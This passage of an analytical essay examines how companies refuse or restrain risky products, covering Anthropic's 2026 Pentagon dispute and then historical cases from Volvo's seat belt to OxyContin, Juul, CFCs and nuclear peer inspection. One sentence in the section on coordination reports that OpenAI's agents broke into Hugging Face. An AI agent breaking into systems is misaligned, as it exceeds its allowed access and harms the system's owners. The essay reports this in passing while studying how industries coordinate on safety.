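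On 27 February 2026, after Amodei refused to back down, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*.

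#### Whether OpenAI's terms were worse

OpenAI's conditions, at least as first published, were weaker than the ones the Pentagon had rejected, although Tom's Hardware called them functionally identical. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two limits and a third on high-stakes automated decisions, but the contract allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had refused. The contract prohibits the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so a later change in policy might weaken the protection. OpenAI says that the contract holds the department to the rules as they stood at signing, but the published clause about human control doesn't specify a date.

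OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs the models in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. Relying on the cloud is an obstacle for a drone that loses its connection, but less of one if a data centre chooses the targets and sends them to the weapon.

Amodei had complained that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. The contract language that OpenAI first published did not mention such purchases. On 2 March, four days after Amodei's statement, OpenAI announced an additional clause that prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. OpenAI may also have been reacting to its customers. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress,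 mention reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at the deal. Still, the dispute drew attention to the wording, so Anthropic probably deserves some credit for the new clause.

In July OpenAI published principles that repeated its three limits, and it now says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders can't check how the limits work in classified systems, and it is unclear whether the department has used any company's model for either of the purposes Anthropic refused to allow. Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back military use of Claude. The fact that OpenAI took over a contract therefore doesn't show that it is causing the harm Anthropic wanted to avoid.

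#### How long the replacement took and what it cost

Signing a new supplier took hours, but moving the work took seven months. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* attributes a delay of about a month to the difficulty of removing Claude from Palantir's Maven Smart System, but Michael said that the Maven work had moved months earlier. Whichever account is right, Claude had become part of the programme that Google left, and the military kept using Claude in operations against Iran during the dispute.

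Amodei had offered to keep Claude available during the transition so that military operations would not suffer. The offer was consistent with his refusal, since he objected to two uses of Claude and not to the department's other work. It also meant that the refusal did not pressure the military by leaving it without a model. Harris and Cho report that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from Google, xAI and six other technology companies on classified systems.

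The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million in total, about 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate it reported that February. By May that rate had passed $47 billion. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. Anthropic's own estimate, reported in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, is that the dispute cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In November the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public.

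Amodei could not have known in February that things would go this well. The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove its safeguards. His refusal is therefore better evidence that he was willing to take a risk than that he was willing to make a large sacrifice.

#### How the courts responded

Anthropic sued over the department's two supply-chain designations, each made under a different law. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the first was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that she also said the department was free to choose another AI supplier. In September a federal appeals court upheld the second designation, 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of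 Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers risks from "any person", so the appeals judges did not have to find that Anthropic had hostile intentions.

The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into Claude, which might then fail to act when the military needed it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought the full court would probably agree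 to hear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

If the ruling stands, the next company to refuse will face a greater risk. The government can bar a designated company's products from its own systems and from other contractors' defence work. A small supplier that depends on the military may not survive such a ban, even if Anthropic could.

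### What separates the cases

| Refusal | Who could step in | Time before a replacement | Harm from the replacement | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talisman's oil stake | ONGC and existing partners | None | Unclear | Future income, offset by a $771 million sale |
| Execution drugs | Few drug makers at first, then pharmacies | Little in Texas, 13 years in South Carolina | Sometimes worse for prisoners | Very small sales |
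| Google's and Facebook's face search | Few companies in 2011, more by 2017 | About six years | Less careful, but with fewer users | Unknown |
| Google's work on Maven | Several contractors | Probably short | Unclear | The contract, and a chance at a larger one |
| Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI and other AI companies | Hours to sign, seven months to move | Unclear | A contract worth up to $200 million and other disputed losses |

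The number of capable suppliers matters because a single one willing to sell can undo a refusal. Suppliers also influence one another. More than 20 drug companies restricted sales, partly because campaigners could point to those that already had. By contrast, when the Pentagon rushed to sign new AI suppliers, each agreement made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic.

A replacement supplier must also be capable of taking over when the company refuses. Buyers were willing to take over a working oil field in Sudan in 2003, but few companies could have competed with Google in face search in 2011. A refusal tends to have less effect as substitutes become cheaper, which is how a start-up came to offer something that only a few large companies could have built six years earlier. A company that wants its refusal to have a lasting effect should therefore be careful about publishing methods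 or selling components that make substitutes cheaper.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. For a prisoner in South Carolina, another 13 years of life was valuable even if the state eventually resumed executions. The delay in face search meant that strangers couldn't easily learn people's names for several more years, but most American legislatures didn't use the time to pass privacy laws. A delay can also do harm, as it did when hospitals lost thiopental. A company that proposes to delay a dangerous technology needs some idea of who will use the extra time and for what.

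None of the refusals stopped the practice or technology in question, but some achieved something. Some executions never took place. Clearview reached far fewer people than a Google product would have, and the Pentagon accepted a written limit on buying data about Americans. Talisman has the weakest claim to have reduced harm, because oil production and revenue continued and the company was paid for leaving. Its exit may still have mattered to employees and shareholders who didn't want a part in the war, but it did little to help the people the war had driven from their homes.

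Most of these companies had plenty of other business. Lundbeck could turn away prisons and keep selling to hospitals, and Anthropic could turn down two military uses and keep its other customers. A frontier AI company that stopped training new models would soon have little to sell, so these cases are better evidence of what companies will do when they can afford to refuse than of whether one would give up its main product.

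## When a company builds a safer version

A company that stays in the market can make design choices it would otherwise leave to competitors. If it starts early enough, those choices may become the standard, because suppliers invest in machines to make the parts, customers get used to the way the product works, and regulators write rules around what already exists. A safe design can then protect people for decades, including those who buy from competitors, but an unsafe one can last just as long.

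It is hard to know early enough which design is safe. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet predict its effects on society. Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes Collingridge's warning that once the need for change is obvious, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". More research at the start may not solve this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects appear only once companies have turned a technology into products and many people have built their lives and businesses around it.

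Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that they could still correct after finding a mistake, rather than rely on better forecasting. For example, an AI company that finds a fault in its model can change the version running on its own computers, but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo largely avoided the dilemma because cars had been killing people for decades before it introduced its three-point seat belt in 1959. The danger was obvious, and adding a belt didn't require redesigning the rest of the car. Few manufacturers fitted belts at the time, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, and the existing ones were uncomfortable and not very safe. They ran either diagonally across the body or straight across the hips. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin combined the two straps into a belt that held both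 the chest and hips and fastened with one hand.

According to TheCollector's *How Did Nils Bohlin Change the Auto Industry?*, the first car with Bohlin's belt went on sale on 13 August 1959, four days before the filing date of the American patent. Volvo let other manufacturers use the design for free, and they could copy it cheaply because it needed only webbing, a buckle and strong attachment points.

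Even so, rivals took years to adopt it. According to SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention*, the belt reached the United States in 1963, and seat belts became standard in new American cars in 1968, when federal rules began to require them. Manufacturers could at first comply with separate lap and shoulder straps, so many American cars did not have a true three-point belt until the 1974 models.

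The free patent removed one obstacle, but customers' reluctance was a bigger one. The New Economy's *How Nils Bohlin invented the three-point safety belt* notes that Ford and Nash had already offered simple belts as an optional extra, and few buyers wanted them. In the early 1980s only about one in seven American drivers wore a belt, and use rose sharply only after states made it compulsory.

Volvo's estimates of the lives saved have varied. When Bohlin died in 2002, the company put the number at more than a million, according to University Volvo's *Automotive History 101*, a page by a car dealer. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, published for the belt's fiftieth anniversary, gives "many hundreds of thousands". Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* again gives at least a million. The American road safety agency estimated that seat belts of all kinds saved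 about 330,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Most of the world's drivers live elsewhere, so a worldwide total of around a million is plausible.

Volvo can't take credit for all of those lives. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had patented a combined lap and shoulder belt in 1955, and another manufacturer would probably have developed a good version eventually. If that would have taken five years, Volvo's contribution was the lives saved by having good belts five years sooner. This is probably a small share of the total, because few people wore belts in the 1960s.

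Later research on seat belt laws found little support for the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers who felt safer would take more risks and kill more pedestrians. But Volvo's belt mainly protected the company's own customers and their passengers, so Volvo could advertise it as a reason to buy its cars. A company that wants to protect bystanders has to find customers who will pay for other people's safety.

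### Smith & Wesson's agreement

In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest handgun maker in the United States, agreed with the Clinton administration and several state and local governments to sell guns in a way that would protect people other than the buyer. The federal housing department, HUD (2000), announced that the company would put locks on all its guns and build "smart gun" technology, which lets only an authorised user fire, into newly designed handguns. Dealers would have to complete a background check before every sale, including at gun shows. According to HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits*, the company also promised that its new guns would not take magazines of more than ten rounds.

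Thirty-two cities and other governments were suing Smith & Wesson when it signed, HeraldNet's *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* reported. The U.S. Treasury Department said that talks began after President Clinton offered to support another lawsuit on behalf of 3,200 public housing authorities. The trade journalist Robert Hausman quoted the company as explaining that it could let others decide its fate or "exercise some control" itself.

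No other major gun maker joined the agreement. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, called it "a futile act of craven self-interest" in *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), and many gun owners stopped buying from the company. Sales fell by 40 per cent according to HuffPost, and by roughly half according to HeraldNet. Smith & Wesson closed two factories. In May 2001 its British owner, Tomkins, sold it for $15 million, and the buyer also took over a $30 million debt to Tomkins. Tomkins had paid more than $100 million for the company in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001).

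Smith & Wesson's losses had other causes besides the boycott. The Los Angeles Times also blamed the lawsuits, and ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* described a national slump in handgun sales as crime fell and fewer people wanted a gun for protection. One large shop in Georgia said its sales had dropped by about 20 per cent in a year. A single shop can't represent the whole country, but Smith & Wesson's losses were so much larger that the boycott probably did serious damage.

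Gun owners seem to have objected less to the locks than to the company's deal with an administration they considered hostile. Several manufacturers, including Smith & Wesson, had already promised in 1997 to supply locks with their handguns. Smith & Wesson's new owner, Saf-T-Hammer, was a small company that made gun locks and planned to include them with Smith & Wesson's products.

The deal may also have changed less than either side first thought. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (April 2000) reported the company's view that most of the deal put existing practice into writing, and that dealers had to follow the new sales rules only for Smith & Wesson guns. The centre, which campaigns for gun control, therefore called the agreement a sham. If the company's reading was right, it was boycotted for fairly modest changes.

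Volvo's competitors gained nothing by ignoring the three-point belt except a small saving on each car. Smith & Wesson's competitors could win its customers by refusing to sign. They could copy the locks cheaply, but smart guns still needed development, and tougher sales rules would have cost them buyers. The people who valued these measures most were city governments and people afraid of being shot, and neither group bought many of the company's pistols. (Police forces did buy them, but the agreement let them order guns without the new safety features.)

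The Bush administration abandoned the agreement before anyone could measure its effect on shootings. Customers who switched brands were no less dangerous than before. In 2005 Congress gave gun makers broad protection from lawsuits like the ones that had pushed Smith & Wesson to negotiate, including its rivals, which had made no concessions. The next year Smith & Wesson introduced a military-style rifle that usually came with a 30-round magazine.

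### Purdue's new OxyContin

Purdue Pharma had much more control over its customers' choices, because it could withdraw the original version of its product. Its painkiller OxyContin, introduced in 1996, releases a large dose of the opioid oxycodone slowly over 12 hours. People who crushed the original pill could get the whole dose at once by swallowing, snorting or injecting it. In August 2010 Purdue replaced that pill with one that was much harder to crush or dissolve. Patients who took the new pill as prescribed could still get the same pain relief.

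Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent over the next four years, according to a national survey. But deaths from heroin, a cheaper and more dangerous opioid, rose steeply over the same period. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) examined whether the new pill had caused the increase.

Alpert and her co-authors compared states, because a national comparison of the years before and after 2010 could not separate the new pill's effect from other changes at about the same time. Florida, for instance, closed many clinics that had been selling opioids with few questions asked. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who said they had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where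 misuse had been most common, but only after 2010.

Heroin deaths followed this pattern closely. Before 2010, states with high and low misuse had similar heroin death rates and trends. The rates began to diverge in 2011. For each additional percentage point of initial misuse, misuse fell by another 0.8 points, and by 2013 there were 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people each year. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives about 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people for every percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse. A full point is more than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island, so the effect in most states was smaller.

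Alpert and colleagues estimated that the new pill caused up to 80 per cent of the national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure is less reliable than the comparison between states, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed. The comparison gave similar results when they left out Florida. States where people misused painkillers in general, rather than OxyContin in particular, did not have the same rise in heroin deaths.

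They found no reduction in total overdose deaths by 2013, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest change. Alpert still hoped for a later benefit, telling the American Economic Association that the new pill might stop some people from starting to misuse opioids.

That benefit had not appeared by 2017, the last year of data in a follow-up study. The study, Powell and Pacula's *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021), found that total overdose deaths had risen faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had once been highest. Their explanation is that the new heroin users enlarged the illegal market, and dealers met the demand by adding fentanyl, a far stronger opioid that was cheap to produce. Fentanyl then got into other drugs, including cocaine. They also found no sign that fewer people were entering treatment for opioid addiction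 for the first time.

Powell and Pacula estimate that the overdose death rate in 2017 was more than double what it would have been with no exposure to the reformulation, a difference of 11.6 per 100,000. They warn that this calculation may extrapolate too far, since it implies that overdose deaths would otherwise have fallen after 2010. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* suggests that in West Virginia, a badly affected state, a general fall in prescription opioid shipments may have mattered more than the new pill. In 2020 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, concluded that the new version had apparently reduced snorting and injecting. But they did not think the data showed that it had reduced overdoses, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Revamped OxyContin hasn't curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020).

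#### Why Purdue changed the pill

Purdue's documents suggest that preventing deaths was not its main reason for changing the pill. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 80 internal documents that lawsuits had made public. Purdue became interested in a crush-resistant pill while another company, Endo, was trying to sell a generic version of OxyContin. In January 2004 a court ruled that Purdue could not enforce its patents. The following month, Purdue's consultants at McKinsey estimated that an "abuse-resistant" version would reach peak American sales of about $2.9 billion a year.

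A McKinsey consultant pointed out in a 2005 email that a new pill's patents would be worth little if Endo could still sell copies of the old one. Purdue slowed work on the new pill when it won its appeal against Endo in 2006, and returned to the idea when American regulation was changing in ways that could help it keep generics out. In Canada, Purdue did not introduce the new version until 2012, when its patents there expired.

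DiMario and colleagues acknowledge that the archive is incomplete and that they can't rule out other motives. Some people at Purdue may well have cared about overdoses. But the company released the safer pill when it suited its business, and in 2013 the FDA stopped accepting applications for generic copies of the original. Purdue's safer design therefore helped it exclude competitors, whereas Volvo had let competitors use its own for free.

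If OxyContin had been hard to crush when it was launched in 1996, some people might not have become addicted. By the time the safer pill arrived in 2010, many people were already dependent on opioids and had dealers who could supply a substitute. Collingridge's dilemma only partly excuses Purdue, since concern about widespread abuse of OxyContin dates from around 2000.

### Juul's e-cigarette

Juul tried to build a less harmful product from the start. Its founders, James Monsees and Adam Bowen, presented the e-cigarette they launched in 2015 as an alternative for adult smokers. Most of the harm from smoking comes from burning tobacco, which an e-cigarette doesn't do. Juul also used a form of nicotine that was less harsh to inhale, so each puff could deliver more of it. This made the device a better substitute for a cigarette, but also easier for teenagers who had never smoked to use.

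There is good evidence that e-cigarettes can help adults quit smoking. In a British trial of 886 smokers, Peter Hajek and colleagues (2019) found that 18 per cent of those given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking a year later, compared with about 10 per cent of those given products such as nicotine patches. The participants used refillable devices and had weekly support at first, so the result may not apply to someone who buys a Juul and uses it without such support.

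Early evidence on Juul itself was less encouraging. Truth Initiative's *JUUL keeps saying its popularity with young people is an accident* reported that 15 per cent of adult tobacco users had tried the product and that only about a third of those had used it to try to quit, successfully or not. That is about 5 per cent of all adult tobacco users. Truth Initiative campaigns against youth tobacco use and criticised Juul. Its figure may also understate switching, because people who tried a Juul out of curiosity might have given up cigarettes later.

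Meanwhile, the share of American high-school students who used e-cigarettes rose from 11.7 per cent in 2017 to 27.5 per cent in 2019, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *FDA Authorization of JUUL is A Threat to Kids* (2026). In a study reported by Medical Xpress (2020), more than half of the 15- to 17-year-olds who had ever used a Juul had never used burning tobacco before, so Juul could not have been helping those teenagers switch from cigarettes.

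Researchers disagree about how many teenagers who vaped went on to smoke. Myers (2019), who led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, told Congress that the National Academies of Sciences had found "substantial evidence" that vaping makes young people more likely to try cigarettes. He also cited a study in which young vapers were four times as likely as others to try smoking. But teenagers who vape may be more inclined to smoke anyway, and smoking in American high schools fell to record lows in the years after the vaping boom. Vaping therefore probably did not turn a large share of teenagers into regular smokers, although many became dependent on nicotine.

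#### Growth and the mission

Juul's share of the American e-cigarette market rose from 24 to 75 per cent in just over a year, according to Truth Initiative. In December 2018 Altria, which sells Marlboro cigarettes in the United States, bought 35 per cent of the company. Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the tobacco industry, notes that Juul expected the investment to accelerate its "success switching adult smokers". Altria could help Juul reach smokers, but it had paid for a share of Juul's future profits, so slower growth would disappoint a very large investor.

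Monsees told Congress in 2019 that Juul had "no incentive to see minors use our products", as Drugwatch reported. The company had reasons to keep minors away, since regulators could ban the product and parents could sue. But it earned money from every refill, whoever used it, and a teenager who became dependent might buy refills for decades. PolicyLab, part of a children's hospital in Philadelphia, argues in *JUUL Ad Campaign “Targets Adult Smokers,” But New Research Shows Youth-focused Past* that the company's earlier marketing contributed to the rise in teenage vaping. In 2022 Juul agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay nearly $440 million to settle an investigation by more than 30 states into its marketing.

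Competitors easily copied the smoother nicotine. When Juul withdrew its fruit and mint flavours in 2019, many teenagers moved to flavoured disposable e-cigarettes from companies such as Puff Bar. Juul's restraint could do little by then, because other companies had already learned from its design what to sell. Vaping among high school students did fall after 2019, to below 8 per cent in 2024. The FDA authorised Juul's products in July 2025, under a law that requires it to weigh the effects on both users and non-users of tobacco.

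### When wider use outweighs the safety gain

A safer product can increase total harm if it attracts enough new users. Suppose the gas company improves the seal on its canisters, so that its gas injures one neighbour for every ten tonnes sold instead of one for every five. Its 40 tonnes a year now injure four people instead of eight. But if farmers who had been using harmless methods buy another 50 tonnes because of the new seal, the company sells 90 tonnes, which injure nine. Because the seal halves the injuries per tonne, it reduces the total only if sales less than double.

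A product like Juul needs a slightly longer calculation, because some users switch from something worse and others would have used nothing. Let *f* be the harm from the new product as a fraction of the harm from the old one. Each person who switches completely avoids 1 − *f*. Each new user adds *f*, or more if using the new product leads some of them to the old one. If a fraction *g* of new users end up with the old product, which they would not otherwise have used, the average harm per new user is *f*(1 − *g*) + *g*. The new product therefore reduces total harm only if the number of new users for each person who switches is below:

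(1 − *f*) / (*f*(1 − *g*) + *g*)

The values below are illustrations, not estimates for any real product.

| Harm of the new product compared with the old | Break-even if no new users move to the old product | If 10% do | If 25% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 new users per switcher | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the new product does only a twentieth of the harm, it can attract many new users for each person who switches and still reduce total harm. That benefit shrinks quickly if some of the new users go on to the old product. People disagree about how harmful Juul is compared with cigarettes, how many of its new users went on to smoke, and how many adults switched because of it, so its overall effect on health is uncertain. Smokers who vape but also keep smoking weaken the case for Juul, because they avoid much less harm than those who switch completely.

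The safer version of OxyContin reduced misuse of OxyContin but pushed some people towards a deadlier drug. If a third of the people who misuse a drug move to something more than three times as deadly, deaths rise even if everyone else stops completely. A company that makes its product safer therefore has to consider what its customers will use instead.

Safeguards could widen the use of AI in much the same way as the gas company's seal. A hospital or an army might use a model with good safeguards for tasks it would never have given to a less reliable one. Each use would be safer, but people would depend on the model for more decisions, including some where a mistake could kill someone.

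The total can also hide who gains and who loses. A smoker who switches to Juul may live longer, but a teenager who would never have smoked gets no benefit and becomes dependent on nicotine. A consequentialist might accept that exchange if enough smokers switched, while a deontologist would say that helping smokers doesn't excuse selling to the teenager. Both would want the company to find out how many of its customers were new to nicotine, even though the findings might give it reason to sell less.

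## When one company's restraint becomes a rule for all

Smith & Wesson lost customers to rivals that had made no safety commitments, and seat belts became standard in American cars only when federal rules required them. A gun maker or carmaker could make its own products safer, but the safety of the whole market depended on its competitors. Companies in this position sometimes agree on a common standard or ask governments to impose one.

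### What each company wants the other to do

The table shows what two companies, A and B, earn in each case, using the invented figures from the earlier discussion of cooperation.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 0, B earns 12 |
| A is careless | A earns 12, B earns 0 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A company earns 2 less by being careful if its rival is careful and 4 less if its rival is careless, so both choose to be careless and earn 4 each, when they would earn 10 each if both were careful. The table leaves out bystanders, who may lose far more from carelessness than either company does.

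A conditional pledge is a promise of restraint that holds only if rivals do the same. Suppose A promises to be careful for as long as B is, and B believes it. If B becomes careless, it earns 12 unless A notices and responds before B has profited, in which case both earn 4. If *d* is the probability that A notices in time, B can expect 12 − 8*d* from cheating and 10 from staying careful, so B does better by staying careful if *d* is above 25 per cent. If being the only careless company earned B 20 instead of 12, *d* would have to be above 62.5 per cent. A race with a very large prize therefore needs much better monitoring than an ordinary market.

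A fine can work even if the companies don't trust each other. In this example it must be more than 4 if inspectors catch every cheat, and more than 8 if they catch only half.

Conditional pledges can also fail without anyone breaking them. If two companies each promise to be careful once the other is, both can stay careless forever and keep their word. Such pledges need a starting date, and usually a third party to confirm that both companies have started. A company that expects its rivals never to meet the condition also gives up nothing by making the pledge.

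Some people in AI already describe their industry this way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao argued that companies had to coordinate to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The month before, Anthropic came close to making a conditional pledge. It said that, if companies could verify one another's compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers did too (quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). This is more a prediction than a promise. Anthropic added that a credible pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Until companies settle those points, their spending on making verification possible is a good test of their sincerity.

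### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements the next year to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, but DuPont reserved the right to judge the evidence itself.

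For the next decade DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls and publicly denied that the science supported cuts, according to Smith (1998). In 1986 it began lobbying for a binding international agreement instead. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut CFC use in industrial countries by about half before the end of the century.

New scientific evidence probably explains the timing of DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont announced the phase-out. Three weeks was too short for the company to have invented a substitute or discovered a new market.

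But DuPont had other reasons to be ready. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable, and that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers a more profitable market in replacements. The United States was also threatening to regulate CFCs on its own, which could have restricted DuPont but not its foreign competitors. DuPont could afford the change, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

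DuPont complained in its *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986) that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone enough incentive to commercialise the alternatives. This was true, but DuPont had spent a decade opposing the regulation that would have provided one. The alternatives cost more, so few customers would buy them while anyone still sold CFCs. Even in March 1988, company officials thought substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The article estimated that a market worth $2.7 billion a year was at stake, and DuPont was ahead of its competitors in working to supply it.

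The Montreal Protocol made it much harder for rivals to take over DuPont's CFC customers. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a producer could not easily escape the rules by moving abroad. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC business, urged all nations to ratify the treaty quickly. Ratification would help protect the ozone layer and enlarge the market for DuPont's new products.

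Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 Montreal Protocol only a partial solution, and gives businesses, including those that used CFCs, much of the credit for strengthening it. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and they later moved the date to 1996. Greenpeace complained in *Du Pont* that the company had promised to stop selling CFCs only in developed countries, and that the treaty let the industry keep profiting from older chemicals elsewhere. Some of the replacements were also powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them.

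The treaty eliminated almost 95 per cent of CFC use, but Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, attributes this largely to the business opportunities it gave producers. He contrasts CFCs with methyl bromide, an ozone-damaging pesticide that countries took much longer to give up. American strawberry growers won exemptions for more than a decade after the 2005 deadline. DuPont's case is therefore good evidence that a company will support a common rule when it has a substitute to sell, but weaker evidence that a company would do so if it had to give up its main product.

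### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

Nuclear operators had no substitute to sell, but they had good reason to fear one another's mistakes. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every nuclear plant in the country.

INPO's teams include staff from other companies' plants, who know where to look for problems. The teams visit each plant about every two years and give it a score. INPO reveals the scores to chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives. A poor score can also raise the plant's insurance premiums.

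The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the nuclear power industry *Hostages of Each Other*. Another serious accident could have turned the public against every plant, however well its owner ran it. Federal law also makes all operators contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers. Most electricity companies had local monopolies when INPO began, so an operator that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless one. In the payoff table, these conditions would reduce the gain from being careless alone and the loss from being careful alone.

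Peer pressure still needed a regulator's backing. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that its management was failing, and the company's top executives left.

Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but its effect is hard to measure because the regulator also tightened its rules and shutdowns cost the companies money. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which neither INPO nor the regulator had caught in time. INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, which may encourage plant staff to admit mistakes but prevents people who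 live nearby from checking whether the inspectors are doing their job.

### Responsible Care

Chemical companies also knew that one disaster could damage them all. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American trade association for chemical makers required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes covering pollution, accidents and transport. The association did not at first require outside inspections, and it did not expel members that ignored the codes.

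Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that about 3,600 American plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals and adjusting for each plant's size and industry. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their industry. Emissions fell among both members and non-members, but King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and if anything, members improved more slowly.

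They concluded that without penalties a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required. That explanation is plausible, but companies reported their own emissions, and those that joined might have differed from the rest in ways the data did not show. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that did not, and estimated that membership increased toxic pollution by about 16 per cent.

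However, the same two economists found in separate research that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. Companies may have worked harder on accidents because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, whereas a few extra tonnes of emissions appear only in a database. If so, shared fate can motivate companies to prevent harms that outsiders notice, but inspections and penalties are needed to reduce less visible harms. The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

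### Screening orders for DNA

A scientist can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. The sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, so someone with enough skill could order the pieces of one and assemble them. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check orders against a database of dangerous sequences and verify their customers' identities. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

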